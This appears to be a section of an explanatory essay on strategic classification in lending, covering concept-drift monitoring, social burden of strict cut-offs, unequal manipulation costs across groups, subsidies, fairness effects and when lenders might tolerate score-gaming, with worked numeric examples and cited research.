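Security researchers have described two opposite mistakes a monitor can make. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) warns that attackers can feed a system misleading data to make it adapt to an artificial change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that a system that treats all new data as corrupted can never adapt to a real change.

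*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) gives three signs of a hostile shift: only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the deployed model, and it makes the model perform worse. These signs suit spam better than lending. At the published cut-off of 0.8 in the loan example, the applicants who raise their scores are all reliable and the lender makes no errors, so a monitor looking for these signs would find no gaming.

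The savings example shows what each mistake costs the lender. The number of apparent savers has risen from 400 to 600, and the lender doesn't know whether the 200 newcomers really saved the money or borrowed it for a day. Suppose the lender earns 3 on each repaid loan and loses 17 on each default, so it breaks even when 85% of borrowers repay.

| Lender's choice | Profit if the newcomers gamed | Profit if they really saved |
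|---|---|---|
| Lend to all 600 | −600 | 600 |
| Refuse all 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Check several months of balances and lend to real savers | 400 | 600 |

If both explanations are equally likely, lending to everyone and refusing everyone both earn nothing on average. Checking earns 500 before the cost of the checks, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.83 per applicant, which is more than a quarter of the profit on a repaid loan. The table leaves out the original savers, who lose their loans if the lender refuses everyone.

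Until the cause is known, the monitor can keep both reference samples and compare new data with each. Storing a second sample takes few resources, and a discarded record of natural features may be impossible to rebuild.

### Relying less on features that are easy to fake

When the evidence points to gaming, the lender can reduce the weight on features people fake most easily, as the Kenyan method did with text messages. Dropping a feature altogether can go too far. In the savings example, it would lead the lender to refuse everybody.

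A more principled choice is to keep only features that cause the outcome. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) consider a bank that sees applicants' income and education. Income may help people repay, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect social background. The bank can set an income threshold high enough that anyone who reaches it will repay, whatever their background. Góis and colleagues prove that such a rule makes no errors once people are willing to change their features far enough, and that this remains true if they become willing to change them further.

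The proof assumes that background matters only within a limited range of incomes, and that everyone in that range can raise their income above it. Few lenders could guarantee this. Without these conditions, a bank that ignores education loses some accuracy, because education carries information. The bank must also know which features are causes. Góis and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data.

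### What a strict cut-off costs qualified people

The lender can also raise the cut-off, which moves part of the cost of gaming onto applicants who deserve a loan. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as

the average, over everyone who is truly qualified, of the lowest cost at which that person could get approved.

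At a cut-off of 0.8, reliable applicants who score between 0.6 and 0.8 spend 0.5 on average, half the value of the loan. They make up half of the reliable applicants. The other half already score above 0.8 and spend nothing, so the social burden is 0.25.

| Published cut-off | Lender's errors | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.56 |

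Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 removes 10 points of error and adds 0.06 to the burden. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 removes another 10 points but adds 0.19, about three times as much. Above 0.8, both the lender and the applicants do worse.

Milli and colleagues prove that if it always takes effort to look more likely to repay and none to look less likely, any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the one a naive lender would choose also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule, which most research on strategic classification looks for, imposes the highest burden of all the rules worth considering.

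They recommend a cut-off between the two extremes. One of their examples is an aid agency that uses a model to find people in need after a disaster. A strict rule would put heavy demands on people who have just lost their homes, while a lenient one would let others take scarce supplies.

They also suggest raising the cut-off gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a rule. For example, self-published romance authors traded methods for gaming Amazon's recommendations in private chat groups. The lender has to plan these increases in advance, since ordinary retraining would stop at 0.7.

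Verification can lower both the social burden and the error rate. If checking bank statements over several months doubled the cost of raising a score falsely, nobody would raise a score by more than 0.1. A cut-off of 0.7 would then make no errors, and the social burden would be 0.125, half the burden of a 0.8 cut-off without checks. The burden would fall by less if applicants had to spend time or money on the checks.

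With many features, a lender may also find rules that are equally accurate and easier on applicants. In experiments on real data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* found that models with similar accuracy imposed very different burdens. The burden tended to be highest for moderately accurate models and lower for the most accurate ones. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to limit the burden on the worst-off group without using data on group membership. On real datasets, this lowered the burden for every group without reducing overall accuracy.

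### When some groups find it harder to respond

The loan example assumes that raising a score is equally hard for everyone. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies what happens when it is harder for one group, as when some students can afford test preparation and repeated attempts and others can't.

Suppose half of the loan applicants, group A, still pay 5 for each unit of score, while the other half, group B, pay 10. Group A can then raise a score by up to 0.2 and group B by up to 0.1. The best cut-off would be 0.8 for group A and 0.7 for group B, but anti-discrimination law usually requires one rule for both.

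| Cut-off | Group A wrongly approved | Group B wrongly refused | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 10% | 5% |

The lender makes the same number of errors at all three cut-offs, so it has no reason to prefer one on accuracy. But the choice matters a great deal to applicants. Every error favours group A or harms group B, and Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for any cut-off a sensible lender would choose.

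The social burden is also unequal. At a cut-off of 0.7, it is 0.06 for group A and 0.12 for group B. At 0.8, it is 0.25 and 0.50, so the gap quadruples. Milli and colleagues show that the gap also grows with the cut-off when two groups face equal costs but qualified members of one group start with lower scores. They found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The scores and repayments were real, but the cost of raising a score was assumed.

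Hu and colleagues prove that paying part of group B's costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender above starts with a cut-off of 0.7 and then pays half of group B's costs. Both groups can now raise their scores by 0.2, so the lender moves the cut-off to 0.8 and makes no errors. A group B applicant at 0.65 used to spend 0.5 and now spends 0.75 after the subsidy. One at 0.75 used to spend nothing and now spends 0.25. Nobody in group B gains, and in group A, unreliable applicants lose their loans and many reliable ones pay more.

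In Hu and colleagues' own example, which uses different cost formulas, the decision-maker pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cut-off from about 0.40 to 0.55. As a result, some qualified members of that group who were approved under the old rule are refused.

The harm comes from the higher cut-off. If the lender had started with a cut-off of 0.8, the subsidy would have brought loans to reliable group B applicants between 0.6 and 0.7. Hu and colleagues say that a decision-maker can avoid the problem by keeping its standard unchanged when it offers help. But at 0.7 the subsidy would also let in unreliable members of group B, and errors would rise from 5% to 10%.

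The effect of a subsidy also depends on what it pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a subsidy that lowers the cost of genuine improvement but not of manipulation. In the model, more people improve, total costs to applicants don't rise, and a large enough subsidy narrows the gap between groups. A lender could apply this by paying for debt advice, provided the advice helps people repay.

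Ordinary fairness requirements don't remove these differences. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) proves that a rule can approve two groups at equal rates and still require one of them to spend more to respond. Barrainkua and colleagues show how an average can hide the same problem. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people in one group and 1,000 in another of the same size, and each has to spend the same amount to reverse the decision. The average cost per refused person is equal, but the second group pays ten times as much in total.

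Podimata describes research on "fairness reversal", in which a rule trained to treat groups equally ends up treating them less equally than an ordinary rule once people respond. This can happen when the rule equalises approvals by refusing more of the advantaged group, whose members can often afford to game their way back in. However, in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues prove that in their model, hiding the fairness requirement lowers the number of qualified people who are approved and makes everyone spend more. They propose publishing a list of possible requirements without saying which one applies.

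Another form of fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that a fixed cut-off can't fully satisfy this requirement, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on either side of the line. Enforcing it can also encourage copying. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who see an approved neighbour and make their own features similar, so that the rule has to treat them alike. More of the refused applicants got in this way when the rule defined "similar" more loosely. An ordinary strategy-robust classifier typically lost 2% to 4% of its accuracy when simulated applicants copied each other. Training on simulated copying recovered accuracy and made decisions more consistent.

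Copying would produce clusters of similar applications around people the lender has already approved, but not necessarily a pile at the cut-off. A monitor could easily mistake these clusters for organised fraud.

### From a pattern to an accusation

A lender can change its rule based on evidence about applicants as a group, but to penalise one person it needs evidence about that person, which piles, rankings and random experiments don't provide. For example, a lender that refused everyone in the pile at a cut-off of 0.8 would turn away half its reliable applicants.

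Innocent behaviour, such as a hospital's fuller record-keeping, can leave the same traces as gaming. In Georgia, a family that sold its cow to buy food would show the same loss of livestock as a family that hid one. Financial advice can also change a score without changing anything else. Keswani and Celis cite a CNBC example of two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit who each received a $1,200 stimulus payment. One used all of it to pay down the card, while the other paid off $600 and saved $600. The first ended up with a higher credit score, although both had the same resources. If many clients of one adviser put their whole payment towards their cards in the same month, a monitor might well suspect a scheme.

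Chang and colleagues, who ranked insurers by their willingness to game, warn that people could use such rankings as a weapon and that the results may reflect structural inequalities. They propose testing the method before anyone adopts it, with a shadowing study that runs the ranking alongside existing audits. Suppose auditors examine the 50 insurers at the top of the ranking and 50 chosen at random. If they confirm upcoding at 20 of the first group and 18 of the second, the ranking is barely better than random selection. If they confirm it at 20 and 5, the ranking is useful for choosing whom to audit, but accusing all of the top 50 on the ranking alone would still have been wrong in 30 cases. The Chicago school system took a similar approach when it retested suspect classes together with randomly chosen ones.

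An audit can be wrong too, so people need a way to contest its result. Barrainkua and colleagues note that people usually lack effective means to do this. They cite independent audits that found limited options for challenging COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending, and VioGén, which Spain uses to assess the risk of gender-based violence. An appeal over suspected gaming should let people show that the new figure is accurate or that the old one was wrong, because either would explain a change without deception.

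Appeals and advice can also be harder for some people to use. Barrainkua and colleagues compare a refused applicant who is told to earn $500 more a month with another who is told to stay in stable work for 24 more months. Someone in insecure work may be unable to follow the second instruction. An appeal that requires years of documents could exclude the same people, so the lender should count the difficulty of appealing as part of the burden on applicants.

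### Should a lender tolerate some gaming?

Keswani and Celis treat some manipulation as a legitimate remedy for wrong decisions. In one of their examples, Black activists change words or post screenshots because platforms suppress posts that mention race, much like the TikTok users who reworded harmless posts. The activists have to spend their own time and effort working around the platform's error.

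In the loan example, whether the lender should tolerate score-raising depends on the cut-off. At 0.6, only unreliable applicants raise their scores, so tolerance would only help people who will default. At 0.8, the applicants who raise their scores are all reliable, and the cut-off would make errors if they didn't. A lender that chose 0.8 and then punished people for raising their scores would reject the applicants it meant to approve.

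The main objection is that tolerance favours people with money, time and information. A reliable applicant in group B who lacks the means to reach 0.8 gets no benefit from it. Keswani and Celis accept this and try to make the opportunity to game more equal by limiting the difference in manipulation costs between groups when they train a classifier. On American credit and income data, this lowered the costs for the minority group.

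What people do to raise their scores also matters. A benefit claimant who adds a true detail makes the record better, and tolerating that is easy to defend. A reliable borrower who borrows savings for the day of the bank statement makes the record worse, even though the loan will be repaid, because apparent savings are then a less reliable sign for everyone else. That is a reason to give reliable borrowers another way to prove themselves, such as a record of rent payments. At a cut-off of 0.8, an applicant with a true score of 0.65 has to spend 0.75 of the loan's value to be approved, so almost any honest form of proof would cost less.
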